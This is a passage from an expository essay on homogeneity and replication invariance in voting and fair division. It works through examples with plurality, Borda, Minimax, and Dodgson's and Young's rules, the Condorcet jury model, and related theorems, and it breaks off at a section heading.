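# Homogeneity and replication invariance in voting and fair division

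## What it means to duplicate every ballot

A voting rule is homogeneous if copying every ballot the same number of times leaves the result unchanged. Homogeneity is a concept in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The matching requirement in fair division, the study of how to split goods among people with different wants, is called replication invariance, where the goods are copied along with the people. Writers on voting usually cite the version of homogeneity in Smith's *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973), which splits each voter into several voters with the same preferences.

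*Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) gives an election in which seven voters rank three candidates, a, b and c. Three voters submit the ranking abc (a first, b second, c last), two submit bac and two submit cba. If every voter is joined by another with an identical ballot, the counts become 6, 4 and 4. The question is whether the winner may then change.

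Under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, a wins with 3 first places against 2 each for b and c, and doubling the ballots makes these counts 6, 4 and 4. The Borda count, which gives a candidate two points for each first place and one for each second, elects b with 9 points against 8 for a and 4 for c. Doubling turns these scores into 18, 16 and 8. The two rules elect different candidates, but doubling changes neither winner.

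It is easy to write a rule whose outcome changes when every ballot is duplicated. Suppose a club's bylaws require at least five first places to win and declare a tie among all candidates if nobody gets that many. With seven voters, nobody does, and all three candidates tie. With fourteen, a has six first places and wins alone. A quorum of ten voters would also change the outcome, because only the doubled election would meet it.

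### The definitions

A profile P is a list of ballots, one for each voter. A voting rule F takes a profile and returns a nonempty set of winners, F(P). The set has more than one member when there is a tie.

Duplicating every ballot changes the size of the electorate, so the rule has to work for electorates of every size. Smith presented this as the main departure from other work in the area, which fixed the population in advance. In *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, Holliday and Pacuit (2023) allow for different sizes by assuming an infinite set of potential voters, from which each election draws a finite number.

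The k-fold replication of P, written kP, is what Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, describe as the union of k copies of the profile that have no voters in common. The twins in 2P are therefore additional people. A rule is homogeneous if

F(kP) = F(P) for every profile P and every whole number k.

The winners need not be single candidates. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) has the same equation for rules that compare whole committees.

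The definition has to cover every whole number k, because a rule can be unaffected by doubling and still fail for another k. Suppose a rule works like plurality except when the number of voters is a multiple of three, in which case every candidate with at least one first place wins. Doubling an electorate never changes whether its size is a multiple of three, so it never changes the winners under this rule. But tripling the seven voters of the example gives 21, and the winners change from a alone to all three candidates.

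Homogeneity is usually accompanied by another condition, anonymity. A rule is anonymous if the outcome does not depend on which voter cast which ballot, so the winners stay the same when any two voters exchange ballots. Voting at a shareholders' meeting is not anonymous in this sense, because some people's votes weigh more than others'.

### Why only the shares count

Together, the two conditions imply that the result can depend only on the share of each type of ballot in the profile.

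To see this, let P have n voters and Q have m voters, and suppose that every type of ballot makes up the same share of both. Take m copies of P and n copies of Q. Each of the enlarged profiles has mn voters, and a ballot type with share s appears smn times in each. So mP and nQ contain the same ballots in the same numbers, and can differ only in who cast them. Hence

F(P) = F(mP) = F(nQ) = F(Q).

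The first and last equalities follow from homogeneity, and the middle one follows from anonymity. The converse holds because neither renaming the voters nor copying all of them changes any share.

The proof enlarges both profiles because copying can make a profile larger but not smaller. Counts of 6, 4 and 4 give the same shares as counts of 9, 6 and 6, but no whole number of copies turns 14 voters into 21. Hadjibeyli and Wilson make the same point algebraically in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules* (2016), where they note that one can get from a profile to its double or triple, but not necessarily from the triple to the double.

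An election can then be described by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. Three candidates allow six rankings, so the example becomes (3/7, 0, 2/7, 0, 0, 2/7), with the rankings in alphabetical order. All such lists together form a simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of a triangle, and a voting rule divides it into regions won by each candidate. The mathematician Donald Saari built a geometry of voting on this picture. In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) note that this approach requires homogeneous rules, and they replace individual voters with a continuous population in which any fraction can hold a given preference. Fractional ballots also become meaningful, since a profile with one and a half ballots of one type and one of another can be given the same result as a profile with three and two.

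The size of the electorate does not itself affect the outcome under a homogeneous rule, so the bylaws with their threshold of five first places are not homogeneous. Hadjibeyli and Wilson count every rule used in practice as anonymous and homogeneous. That seems right for methods of counting ballots, but the claim has to exclude quorums and thresholds that an organisation sets as absolute numbers.

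### Ties and named voters

Homogeneity requires the set of winners to stay the same when every ballot is copied. It combines upward homogeneity, which means that no original winner loses after the copying, with downward homogeneity, which means that no original loser wins. Holliday and Pacuit (2024) check each condition separately in *Source code for pref_voting.invariance_axioms*, part of a software library for testing voting rules.

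The club's bylaws violate the upward condition in the example, since b and c drop out of the tie. A rule from *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) violates the downward condition. It uses plurality when the number of voters is odd and elects everyone with at least one first place when the number is even, so a wins with seven voters, but a, b and c all win with fourteen. The rule fails homogeneity even though multiplying the electorate never turns a winner into a loser, since a plurality winner always has at least one first place.

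In their paper on May's theorem, Holliday and Pacuit assume only the weak version, that the winners in P remain among the winners in 2P, because their proof needs nothing stronger. They acknowledge that some readers will find the distinction hair-splitting. The weak version is harmless in a proof whose other axioms rule out excessive ties. On its own, however, it permits a rule that declares every candidate a winner, and so decides nothing, whenever the number of voters is even.

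A homogeneous rule that is not anonymous can depend on more than the share of voters who cast each ballot. Anonymity often fails in tie-breaking. Suppose Ann ranks a over b, Ben ranks b over a, and Ann, as chair, has a casting vote, so a wins. If every ballot is duplicated and Ann keeps her casting vote, a still wins, as homogeneity requires. But if Ann and Ben exchange ballots, b wins, although each ranking still has half the votes.

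In contrast, Holliday and Pacuit give a rule that meets the weak version but fails the strict one. The rule singles out two voters in advance. If they are the only voters and their rankings are exact opposites, the first voter's favourite wins. In all other cases the rule uses Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If the two-person electorate is doubled, the special clause no longer applies. Every head-to-head contest is then tied, so all the candidates win, including the original winner.

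Personal voting weights cause a similar problem. If Ann ranks a first with a weight of 3 and Ben ranks b first with a weight of 1, a wins. If their twins then have weights of 1 and 4, b wins the doubled election by 5 to 4.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson observe that some authors leave it unclear whether a homogeneous rule must be anonymous. Their definition starts from the shares, so it implies anonymity. Breaking ties by the alphabetical order of the candidates preserves homogeneity, because the tied set, and therefore its first member, depends only on the shares. However, this tie-breaking does not treat the candidates equally.

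### Partial duplication, double voting and near-copies of candidates

Homogeneity applies only when every ballot is multiplied by the same factor. Duplicating just the two cba ballots in the example changes the counts to 3, 2 and 4, so c now wins under plurality. This does not violate homogeneity, because the share of cba voters has risen from 2/7 to 4/9.

In the count, one person voting twice is a case of partial duplication. If a single cba voter casts a second identical ballot, the counts are 3, 2 and 3, and a and c tie under plurality. Homogeneity does not protect against this. If every voter cast exactly one identical extra ballot, the ballots would match those in 2P and a homogeneous rule would still give the honest result, but that is not a practical safeguard. The extra ballots in 2P also come from twins with interests of their own, whereas someone who votes twice is still one person.

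The word "cloning" can also cause confusion because writers on voting use it for both voters and candidates. Brandt, in *Some Remarks on Dodgson's Voting Rule* (2009), treats the two as separate tests. Cloning a candidate means adding a near-copy that every voter ranks right next to the original, which makes each ballot longer without changing the number of ballots.

Copying every voter and adding a near-copy of a candidate are separate tests, and a rule can pass either one and fail the other. If two voters rank x above y and three rank y above x, the Borda count elects y by 3 points to 2. If x′, a near-copy of x, is then inserted immediately below x on every ballot, as in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, the scores become 7 for x, 6 for y and 2 for x′, so x wins. Yet the Borda count is homogeneous, because copying all voters multiplies every score by the same number.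 The rule that separates odd from even electorates is immune to near-copies inserted in this way but fails when the voters double. Dodgson's rule, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of adjacent candidates on the ballots to beat every rival head to head, fails both tests in Brandt's examples.

### Utilities and three ways to combine them

So far ballots have been rankings. They can also carry numbers. A voter's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that voter, and a utility function lists these numbers for all outcomes. A profile is then a list of utility functions, one for each voter, and kP contains k voters with each function. Three rules for such profiles will come up repeatedly:

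- The sum rule, also known as the utilitarian rule, chooses the outcome with the largest total of the voters' utilities.
- The Nash rule, or maximum Nash welfare, chooses the outcome with the largest product. It needs utilities of zero or more, and an outcome that leaves anyone at zero has a product of zero.
- The leximin rule makes the worst-off voter as well off as possible. If outcomes tie on that, it compares the second worst-off, and so on upwards.

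Suppose Cara, Dan and Eve must choose between x, y and z, with these utilities:

| Outcome | Cara | Dan | Eve | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| y | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 4 |
| z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The sum rule chooses x, the Nash rule y and the leximin rule z. The leximin rule would rank a fourth outcome with utilities 5, 6 and 5 above z, because the two outcomes tie on the lowest and second-lowest utilities and the fourth outcome has the higher third utility, 6 against 5.

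When ballots contain numbers, copying voters can be confused with rescaling their utilities. Rescaling multiplies one voter's utilities by a constant and adds no voters. Multiplying Eve's utilities by ten makes them 10, 40 and 50. The sums become 28, 52 and 60, so the sum rule switches from x to z. The lowest utilities become 9, 4 and 5, so the leximin rule switches from z to x. The Nash rule still chooses y, because all three products grow tenfold.

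Some rules deliberately rescale each voter's utilities. One is relative utilitarianism, an example in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026), which makes them run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best and then adds them up. In the table, this gives x a total of 2, y 1.5 and z 1.2, with or without the tenfold change to Eve's numbers. Mathematicians also call a function "homogeneous" if multiplying its input by a constant multiplies its output by the constant's absolute value. Hadjibeyli and Wilson warn readers not to confuse the two meanings.

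Under the sum rule, doubling Eve's utilities has the same effect as adding a second Eve, since either change brings each outcome's total to 20 and all three tie. Under the Nash rule, the effects differ. Doubling her utilities doubles every product, so y still wins, while adding a second Eve changes the products to 81, 512 and 625, so z wins.

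## Reasons for and against letting only proportions count

Suppose every voter brings a twin to the election who casts the same ballot. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025), in *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, think a rule that then elected someone else would be hard to justify to these voters. They regard the violation of homogeneity by Dodgson's rule as a defect, and H. P. Young called it absurd.

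Copying every ballot creates no new disagreement. If each voter is joined by a twin who votes the same way, a 3-to-2 lead becomes 6 to 4, and both sides have grown by the same factor. The argument for homogeneity also needs the premise that the result should change only when the division of opinion changes. That premise can be disputed, and it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because homogeneity and anonymity together amount to the requirement that only the shares count. But if a won before the twins arrived and b wins afterwards, a's supporters have a specific complaint, because b's side received nothing that their own side did not also receive.

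Smith, whose 1973 paper (*Econometrica*, volume 41, issue 6) is the usual source for the axiom, had a broader reason for letting the size of the electorate vary. Varying it allowed Smith to require that if each of two groups of voters prefers A to B, the two groups together also prefer A to B. Smith called this requirement separability, and it leads to another argument for homogeneity.

### Merging an electorate with its copy

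Reinforcement is a similar condition on winners. If two separate electorates share some winning outcomes, exactly those outcomes win when the electorates merge. For an anonymous rule, homogeneity follows in one line:

F((k+1)P) = F(kP) ∩ F(P) = F(P).

Two copies of a profile P have the same set of winners, F(P), so reinforcement makes F(P) the result for 2P. Adding a third copy gives F(P) again by the same step, as does each further copy.

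The proof depends on anonymity because the copy consists of different people. A rule that gives each voter a personal weight and adds up the weighted first places satisfies reinforcement, since the totals of two electorates add. Yet it fails homogeneity in the earlier example of Ann, Ben and their twins. The twins on their own elect Ben's candidate, so the two electorates have no winner in common and reinforcement does not apply.

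Reinforcement implies homogeneity, but Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018) show in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* that the reverse fails for rules that combine yes-or-no judgments on logically connected questions. Any rule that depends only on which answers have a majority is homogeneous, because copying everyone equally leaves the majorities unchanged, but two such rules in the paper fail reinforcement.

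Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, shows the same thing for elections:

| Electorate | Ballots | Head-to-head results | Minimax winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six voters | 2 abc, 2 bca, 2 cab | a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 2 | a, b and c |
| Three voters | 2 acb, 1 cab | a beats b by 3 to 0 and c by 2 to 1 | a |
| All nine | all of the above | c beats a by 5 to 4 and b by 5 to 4 | c |

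Only a wins in both electorates, so reinforcement requires a to win the merged election. Minimax elects c instead, so it violates reinforcement. It is still homogeneous, because replacing each voter with k copies multiplies every lead by k and doesn't change which candidate has the smallest worst defeat.

The nine ballots create the same difficulty for many other rules. A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every rival head to head, and a Condorcet-consistent rule elects that candidate alone whenever one exists. Such a rule must elect a in the group of three and c in the group of nine. If a is among the winners in the group of six, the rule fails reinforcement. If only b or c wins there, swapping the candidates' names in the group of three produces the same failure, because the six ballots are symmetric among the three candidates.

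Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that with three or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent rule for choosing winners satisfies reinforcement. In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters used a computer search to find how many voters it takes for this conflict to arise when there are exactly three candidates. Some versions of Minimax with extra tie-breaking satisfy reinforcement with up to seven voters, but no Condorcet-consistent rule does with eight or more.

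This weakens the argument from reinforcement. Anyone who wants Condorcet winners elected has to reject reinforcement, at least for rules that return winners. Rules that return whole rankings can satisfy both Condorcet's principle and reinforcement for rankings. Young and Levenglick show that Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise preferences on the ballots, does so. It is essentially the only rule that satisfies both while treating the candidates equally.

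A supporter of Minimax can also keep reinforcement only for the case the proof uses, where an electorate is merged with its own copy. In the table, the groups of six and three divide differently over the candidates, so merging them changes who beats whom. Merging an electorate with its copy never changes this, so the usual reason for making an exception to reinforcement doesn't apply to homogeneity.

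### When one option has a head start

Another argument for letting only proportions count is that the number of voters is no reason to prefer one candidate to another. A rule that uses plurality when the number of voters is odd and another method when it is even may treat the candidates equally, but its outcome depends on a fact that has nothing to do with any of them.

This seems right when the candidates start level. It is less clear when one option is a default, such as keeping the present law or acquitting a defendant. The number of voters may then bear on whether there is enough support, or enough evidence, to depart from the default. (Homogeneity also conflicts with limits on aggregation, the view that many small gains cannot add up to outweigh one large loss.)

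Quorums are the simplest case. A club that requires ten voters for a valid decision sets an absolute number so that a few members who happen to turn up cannot bind the rest. A candidate for office may need 500 signatures because each extra candidate makes the ballot longer for everybody, and the organisers want to see that a certain number of people care. In both cases, doubling the number of people helps achieve what the threshold is for, so it is reasonable for the result to change.

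Some of these rules are homogeneous if the profile includes people who do not vote. Suppose the club has 30 members, the quorum is a third of the membership, and only seven vote, so the vote is invalid. If only the seven voters are duplicated, 14 of 37 members vote and the quorum of 13 is met, but this duplicates only part of the profile because it leaves out the absent members. If all 30 members are duplicated, 14 of 60 vote and the quorum is 20, so the vote is still invalid. A fixed quorum of ten is not homogeneous even if the profile includes absent members, because duplicating everyone raises the number of voters from seven to 14 and makes the vote valid.

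A defender of the axiom can also assign thresholds to a separate stage. Signatures settle who is on the ballot before anyone votes, and homogeneity can then apply to the count. This works less well for a referendum in which low turnout leaves the law unchanged, because the quorum helps decide which side wins. It seems better to concede that absolute numbers matter in such cases and limit the axiom to choices without a default.

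### Ballots as evidence

The other main objection applies when a question has a right answer and the ballots are evidence about it. Condorcet's jury model has two possible answers. Whichever answer is true, each voter independently picks it with the same probability p, greater than one half.

In this model, each vote for a multiplies the odds that a is right by p/(1 − p), and each vote against a divides them by the same number. Opposing votes cancel, which leaves

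odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (p/(1 − p))^m,

where m is a's lead in votes. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives an equivalent formula from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Neither the number of voters nor the share for a appears in it except through the lead.

Suppose each ballot is right with probability 0.6, so that each vote in the lead multiplies the odds by 1.5. Before the vote, the odds that a is right are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If five of seven voters choose a, the lead is 3 and the odds become 0.25 × 1.5³ = 0.84. The probability that a is right is then about 46%, so a rule that picks the more probable answer rejects a. If every ballot is duplicated, a has ten of 14 votes and a lead of 6. The odds become 0.25 × 1.5⁶ = 2.85, and the probability is about 74%. The rule now accepts a, although a's share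 of the vote is the same.

List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 for conviction with one that votes 507 to 493. If the prior probability of guilt is the same and the jurors are equally competent, the second vote is stronger evidence of guilt because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

Treating ballots as evidence does not by itself violate homogeneity. Let L(x, P) be the probability of receiving exactly the ballots in P if x is the right answer. Because the ballots are independent, this is a product with one factor for each ballot, so

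L(x, kP) = L(x, P)^k.

A maximum-likelihood rule picks the answer x with the highest likelihood L(x, P), the probability of the observed ballots P if x is correct. If voters' accuracy does not depend on how many of them there are, copying every ballot k times raises each likelihood to the power k. This does not change which is largest, so the rule is homogeneous. A rule with a prior instead compares r(x) × L(x, P)^k, where r(x) is the probability of x before the vote. Copying does not change r(x), so the prior matters less as k grows. In the example, the prior determines the result only when k = 1.

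A strict standard of proof can have the same effect as an uneven prior. Suppose the odds before the vote are even, but a court convicts only if guilt is at least 90% probable. With p = 0.6, guilt is 77% probable after a lead of 3 votes and 92% probable after a lead of 6, so the court acquits after a vote of 5 to 2 for guilt but convicts after a vote of 10 to 4.

### Can the evidential objection be answered?

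One reply is that twins who merely repeat the originals' ballots provide no new evidence. This is true, so the formula does not apply to literal copying. However, a voting rule has only the ballots as input, with no information about how the voters reached their views. The members of a jury of 14 that splits 10 to 4 may all have thought independently, and homogeneity still requires the same verdict as for a jury of seven that splits 5 to 2.

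Another reply is to reject the assumptions about competence. List shows that the lead is no longer all that matters if jurors are better at recognising innocence than guilt, or the reverse. As the jury grows, a fixed lead for "guilty" becomes stronger evidence if jurors are better at recognising innocence, and weaker evidence if they are better at recognising guilt. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, drop the assumption that p is known and use the vote as evidence about it. The probability of guilt then depends on the size of the jury as well as on the lead, because a vote of 507 to 493 suggests that the jurors are hardly better than chance. But neither change makes the share sufficient on its own.

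*What is special about the proportion?* (List 2003) shows that, with the rest of Condorcet's model in place, the probability of guilt depends only on the share of votes for guilt if and only if competence falls with the size of the jury in one particular way. In the example, p would have to drop from 0.6 with seven voters to about 0.55 with 14, so that a lead of 6 among 14 is exactly as strong evidence as a lead of 3 among seven. With 700 voters, p would be about 0.501. The right answer's expected lead would then stay at around 1.4 votes at every size, while the random variation in the vote grew with the jury. The Condorcet jury theorem, which states that a majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right, would therefore fail. List does not claim to know whether competence behaves this way in practice, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did.

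Requiring a fixed share of the votes can prevent large juries from finding the truth. If each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.6 and conviction takes two thirds of the votes, the probability of conviction approaches zero as the jury grows, because the share of "guilty" votes settles near 60%. Requiring a fixed lead does not cause this problem.

I think the better reply is that many votes are not attempts to discover a fact. List accepts that a required share may protect minorities, since a three-quarters rule gives a veto to any group larger than a quarter. The US Constitution requires three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. When there were 13 states, this meant ten to three, a lead of 7. (List gives a lead of 5, from nine states to four, but nine is less than three quarters of 13.) With 50 states, a lead of at least 7 would take only 29 states, but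 the three-quarters rule requires 38. If the aim is to protect a minority of a given relative size, the required share should stay fixed.

### How the axiom works in theorems

Homogeneity also matters as an assumption in proofs about other properties, such as being margin-based. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. A rule is margin-based if it gives the same result for any two profiles with the same margins. Minimax and the Borda count are margin-based in their standard forms, but plurality is not.

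When every ballot is a strict ranking, Ding and colleagues do not need homogeneity. They prove that a rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies two conditions:

- Preferential Equality: if two voters both rank x immediately above y, it makes no difference to the result which of them swaps x and y.
- Neutral Reversal: adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings does not change the result.

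When ballots may contain ties anywhere in the ranking, a homogeneous rule is margin-based exactly when it satisfies Neutral Reversal and Tiebreaking Compensation. Tiebreaking Compensation means that the result stays the same if two voters with the same candidates tied break the tie in opposite orders. Here the proof does use homogeneity, because a ballot with a tie may have no partner with the same tie. Doubling the profile provides one, so the tie can be broken one way on the original ballot and the opposite way on the copy. Once all the ballots are strict, the argument for strict rankings applies.

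This theorem is false without homogeneity. A counterexample combines two margin-based rules that sometimes disagree, using one when the number of voters is even and the other when it is odd. The combined rule satisfies Neutral Reversal and Tiebreaking Compensation. But adding a voter who ranks all the candidates equal changes no margin and can still change the winner, because it changes which rule applies. This cannot happen with strict rankings, because the margins are then even if and only if the number of voters is even.

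The other theorem concerns the no-show paradox, in which a voter gets a better result by staying at home. Brandt and colleagues study it for three candidates and strict rankings. Since there may be several winners, they compare results by the voter's favourite among them. A rule satisfies optimist participation if voting never leaves a voter with a worse favourite winner than staying at home. They prove that every homogeneous, Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies optimist participation is a refinement of Minimax, which they call maximin. This means that the rule's winners are always among the Minimax winners, though it may break ties between them.

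The theorem does not assume anonymity or equal treatment of candidates. Some refinements of Minimax do not avoid the paradox. If the rule must also be continuous, meaning that enough copies of one electorate can outvote any fixed second electorate, only Minimax itself remains. With four or more candidates, no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies optimist participation.

A profile of nine voters shows where the proof needs homogeneity. Three voters submit abc, three bca, two cab and one acb. Candidate a beats b by a margin of 3, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1, so Minimax elects a. Suppose another rule meets the three conditions but elects c as well. By homogeneity, c is still among the winners when the profile is doubled and the margins are 6, 6 and 2. Adding one voter with the ranking bca changes the margins to 5 for a over b, 7 for b over c and 3 for c over a.

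In this profile of 19 voters, only a can win. If b won, four voters with the ranking bac could join, and optimist participation would require their favourite, b, to keep winning. But a would now beat both rivals by 1, so a Condorcet-consistent rule would have to elect a alone. Adding six voters with the ranking cba instead rules out c in the same way, because b would become the Condorcet winner. The 19th voter, who ranks a last, has therefore changed a result that included c to a win for a alone and would have been better off not voting, which contradicts optimist participation.

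The argument fails without the doubling. If the voter with the ranking bca joins the original nine, the margins become 2, 4 and 2, and Minimax elects a and b. Since b is the new voter's first choice, there is no paradox. Brandt and colleagues use the same nine ballots to show that the theorem needs homogeneity. Their counterexample is a rule that agrees with Minimax except on this profile, where it elects both a and c. The rule is Condorcet-consistent and satisfies optimist participation, but it is not a refinement of Minimax. It violates homogeneity because c stops winning when every ballot is duplicated.

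## Voting rules that fail because ballots come in whole numbers

Some rules fail homogeneity even though nothing in their definitions mentions the size of the electorate. The best-known examples are Dodgson's rule and Young's rule. Both elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise they elect the candidate who comes closest to being one, and they measure closeness in different ways:

- Dodgson's rule counts swaps. A candidate's score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots that would make the candidate beat every rival. The lowest score wins.
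- Young's rule counts removed ballots. A candidate's score is the smallest number of ballots whose removal would leave the candidate at least level with every rival. Again the lowest score wins.

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, wrote about counting swaps in an 1876 pamphlet. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson’s Rule and Young’s Rule*, credit him with the rule that bears his name. Brandt doubts this, because the pamphlet concludes that there should be no election when majorities persistently form a cycle. H. P. Young published the other rule in 1977. Some later papers change the definitions without saying so, either by letting a tie with every rival suffice for Dodgson's rule or by requiring an outright win over every rival for Young's.

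### Rounding up each defeat separately

Reversing the order of two candidates on one ballot takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so the difference between them changes by two. A candidate who trails a rival by d votes therefore needs more than d/2 reversals to overtake the rival, so the minimum is the next whole number above d/2. If the rival is ranked directly above the candidate on enough ballots, each reversal takes one swap.

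Suppose candidate a loses to four rivals by 1 vote each, and candidate b loses to one rival by 5 votes. Reversing a's defeats takes one swap each, 4 in all, while reversing b's takes 3, so b is closer to beating everyone. With five copies of every ballot, a loses to each of the four rivals by 5 votes and needs three swaps for each, 12 in all. Candidate b loses by 25 votes and needs 13, so a is now closer.

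| Copies of each ballot | Swaps for a | Swaps for b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 |

Without rounding, a would need 2 swaps per copy and b would need 2.5. Rounding adds at most one swap for each defeat, so it adds at most four swaps for a and one for b. These extra swaps matter less as the number of copies grows. Six copies produce another tie, but a stays ahead from seven copies on.

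### A complete example with twelve voters

Brandt gives an election with twelve voters and four candidates in which Dodgson's rule changes its winner:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | dcab |
| 2 | bcad |
| 2 | cabd |
| 2 | dbca |
| 2 | abcd |
| 1 | adbc |
| 1 | dabc |

Candidate a beats b by 8 to 4 and d by 7 to 5, but loses to c by 8 to 4. Candidate b beats c by 8 to 4, and d ties with both b and c. A candidate needs seven of the 12 votes to beat a rival, so a is three votes short against c. Candidate d is two votes short against a and one short against each of b and c.

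In this election every missing vote costs exactly one swap. For example, c stands directly above a on eight ballots, and swapping the two on any three of them makes a the Condorcet winner. The scores are:

| Candidate | 12 voters | 24 voters | 36 voters | k copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2k + 1 |
| b | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2k + 2 |
| c | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2k + 2 |
| d | 4 | 5 | 6 | k + 3 |

Candidate a wins the original election, a and d tie when every ballot is doubled, and d wins alone when every ballot is tripled. As the last column shows, d fails to win three contests, losing one and tying two. A tie remains a tie when the ballots are copied, and one extra vote still breaks it. Breaking d's two ties therefore takes two swaps however large the electorate becomes, while the number of swaps needed to reverse a's defeat grows with every copy.

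Requiring only a tie with every rival, instead of an outright win, would fix the problem in this election but not in general. The scores here would be 2k for a, b and c and k for d, so d would win at every size. But the changed rule still fails in an older example by Peter Fishburn, described by Hadjibeyli and Wilson, with seven voters and eight candidates. Seven of the candidates, a₁ to a₇, appear in rotation, so the first ballot lists them in order, the second starts with a₂ and ends with a₁, and so on. The eighth candidate, x, is fifth on every ballot.

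Each of the seven rotating candidates stands above x on four ballots, so x loses to each by 1 vote and needs 7 swaps. Candidate a₁ loses to a₇ by 5 votes, to a₆ by 3 and to a₅ by 1, so it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 swaps. The other rotating candidates are in the same position, so all seven win. When every ballot is tripled, x needs 14 swaps and each of the others needs 15, so x wins alone. If ties are enough, doubling the ballots already elects x, which then needs 7 swaps while each of the others needs 9. Exact ties are impossible with an odd number of voters, so swap counts are still rounded up under either definition.

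### Removing ballots instead of changing them

Under Young's original definition, rounding does not arise for a candidate who loses to only one rival. Removing one ballot changes a head-to-head difference by one vote, so a candidate who trails by d votes needs d removals, or kd if every ballot is copied k times. Rounding can matter when a candidate loses to several rivals. Removing a ballot helps the candidate against everyone ranked higher on it and hurts the candidate against everyone ranked lower, so the best solution may require removing a fractional number of ballots of each kind.

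Fishburn showed that Young's rule fails by adapting a profile of Young's with 37 voters and five candidates, according to Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel (2001), in *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections*. Eleven voters are enough to see how the failure happens if a change from a tie to a single winner counts:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | bcdea |
| 2 | cdaeb |
| 2 | dabec |
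| 2 | abced |
| 2 | eabcd |
| 1 | ebcda |

Candidate e loses to each of the other four by 6 to 5. The ballots worth removing are in the first four rows, where e is ranked below three rivals and above one. Removing one ballot from each of two of these rows still leaves e behind two rivals, but removing one from each of three rows leaves e tied with three rivals and ahead of the fourth, so e's score is 3.

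Candidate a also has a score of 3. Its only defeat is by 7 to 4 against d, and removing the two bcdea ballots and the ebcda ballot turns this into a 4 to 4 tie without creating a new defeat. Each of the other candidates has a defeat by at least 5 votes, so a and e share the win.

When every ballot is doubled, a's score doubles to 6, but e's rises only to 4, so e becomes the sole winner. Removing one ballot from each of the first four rows gains e three votes and loses it one against every rival, which is just enough to turn its four 2-vote defeats into ties. In the original election, removing half a ballot from each of these rows would have had the same effect, if ballots could be split.

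### Letting ballots split

Fishburn's repair is to make enough copies for the rounding to disappear. If S(c, P) is candidate c's score in profile P, the repaired score is

S*(c, P) = lim S(c, qP)/q as q → ∞.

The division by q turns the score back into a cost per copy. The new rule is homogeneous because k copies of P multiply every candidate's repaired score by k:

S*(c, kP) = k × S*(c, P).

In the twelve-voter election, the repaired Dodgson scores are 2 for a, b and c and 1 for d. The repaired rule therefore elects d at every size, including the original size, where Dodgson's rule elects a. In Fishburn's example, x has a repaired score of 3.5 and each of the others has 4.5, so x wins. The repaired rule still elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. That candidate has a score of 0, while every other candidate has at least one defeat and therefore a positive score, even without rounding.

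The repair also makes Dodgson's rule much easier to compute. Finding a winner under the original rule is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to finish within a time bounded by a fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the size of the election. Rothe and colleagues proved that finding a winner is also NP-hard under the version of Young's rule that requires outright wins.

The reason lies in the whole numbers. Calculating c's Dodgson score means deciding, for each kind of ballot i and each number of places j, on how many ballots of that kind c should move up j places. If xᵢⱼ is that number, the task is to make

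Σ j × xᵢⱼ

as small as possible, while using each ballot once and gaining enough votes against every rival. All these conditions are linear, meaning that they only add up multiples of the unknowns. But the unknowns have to be whole numbers, and that restriction makes such problems hard in general.

With q copies of each ballot, candidate c can move up two places on some copies and stay put on others. As q grows, the proportion of copies on which c moves can take any fractional value. This removes the restriction to whole numbers and leaves an ordinary linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Conversely, if the best solution uses fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3, six copies of each ballot turn it into a solution in whole numbers. Rothe and colleagues used this argument to show that the winner under the repaired Dodgson rule can be computed in polynomial time. Young had already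 found a linear program for the repaired version of his own rule.

McCabe-Dansted (2010), in *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity*, goes further and attributes the difficulty of computing Dodgson's rule to its failure of homogeneity. That seems too strong as a general explanation. Kemeny's rule is homogeneous but just as hard to compute, while two of McCabe-Dansted's own rules are easy to compute but not homogeneous. In Dodgson's case, both problems come from the restriction to whole numbers, and allowing fractions removes them.

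Brandt notes that under the homogeneous version, a winning candidate can still lose after some voters rank that candidate higher, and adding a near-copy of a candidate can still change the result.

### How close a homogeneous rule can stay to Dodgson's

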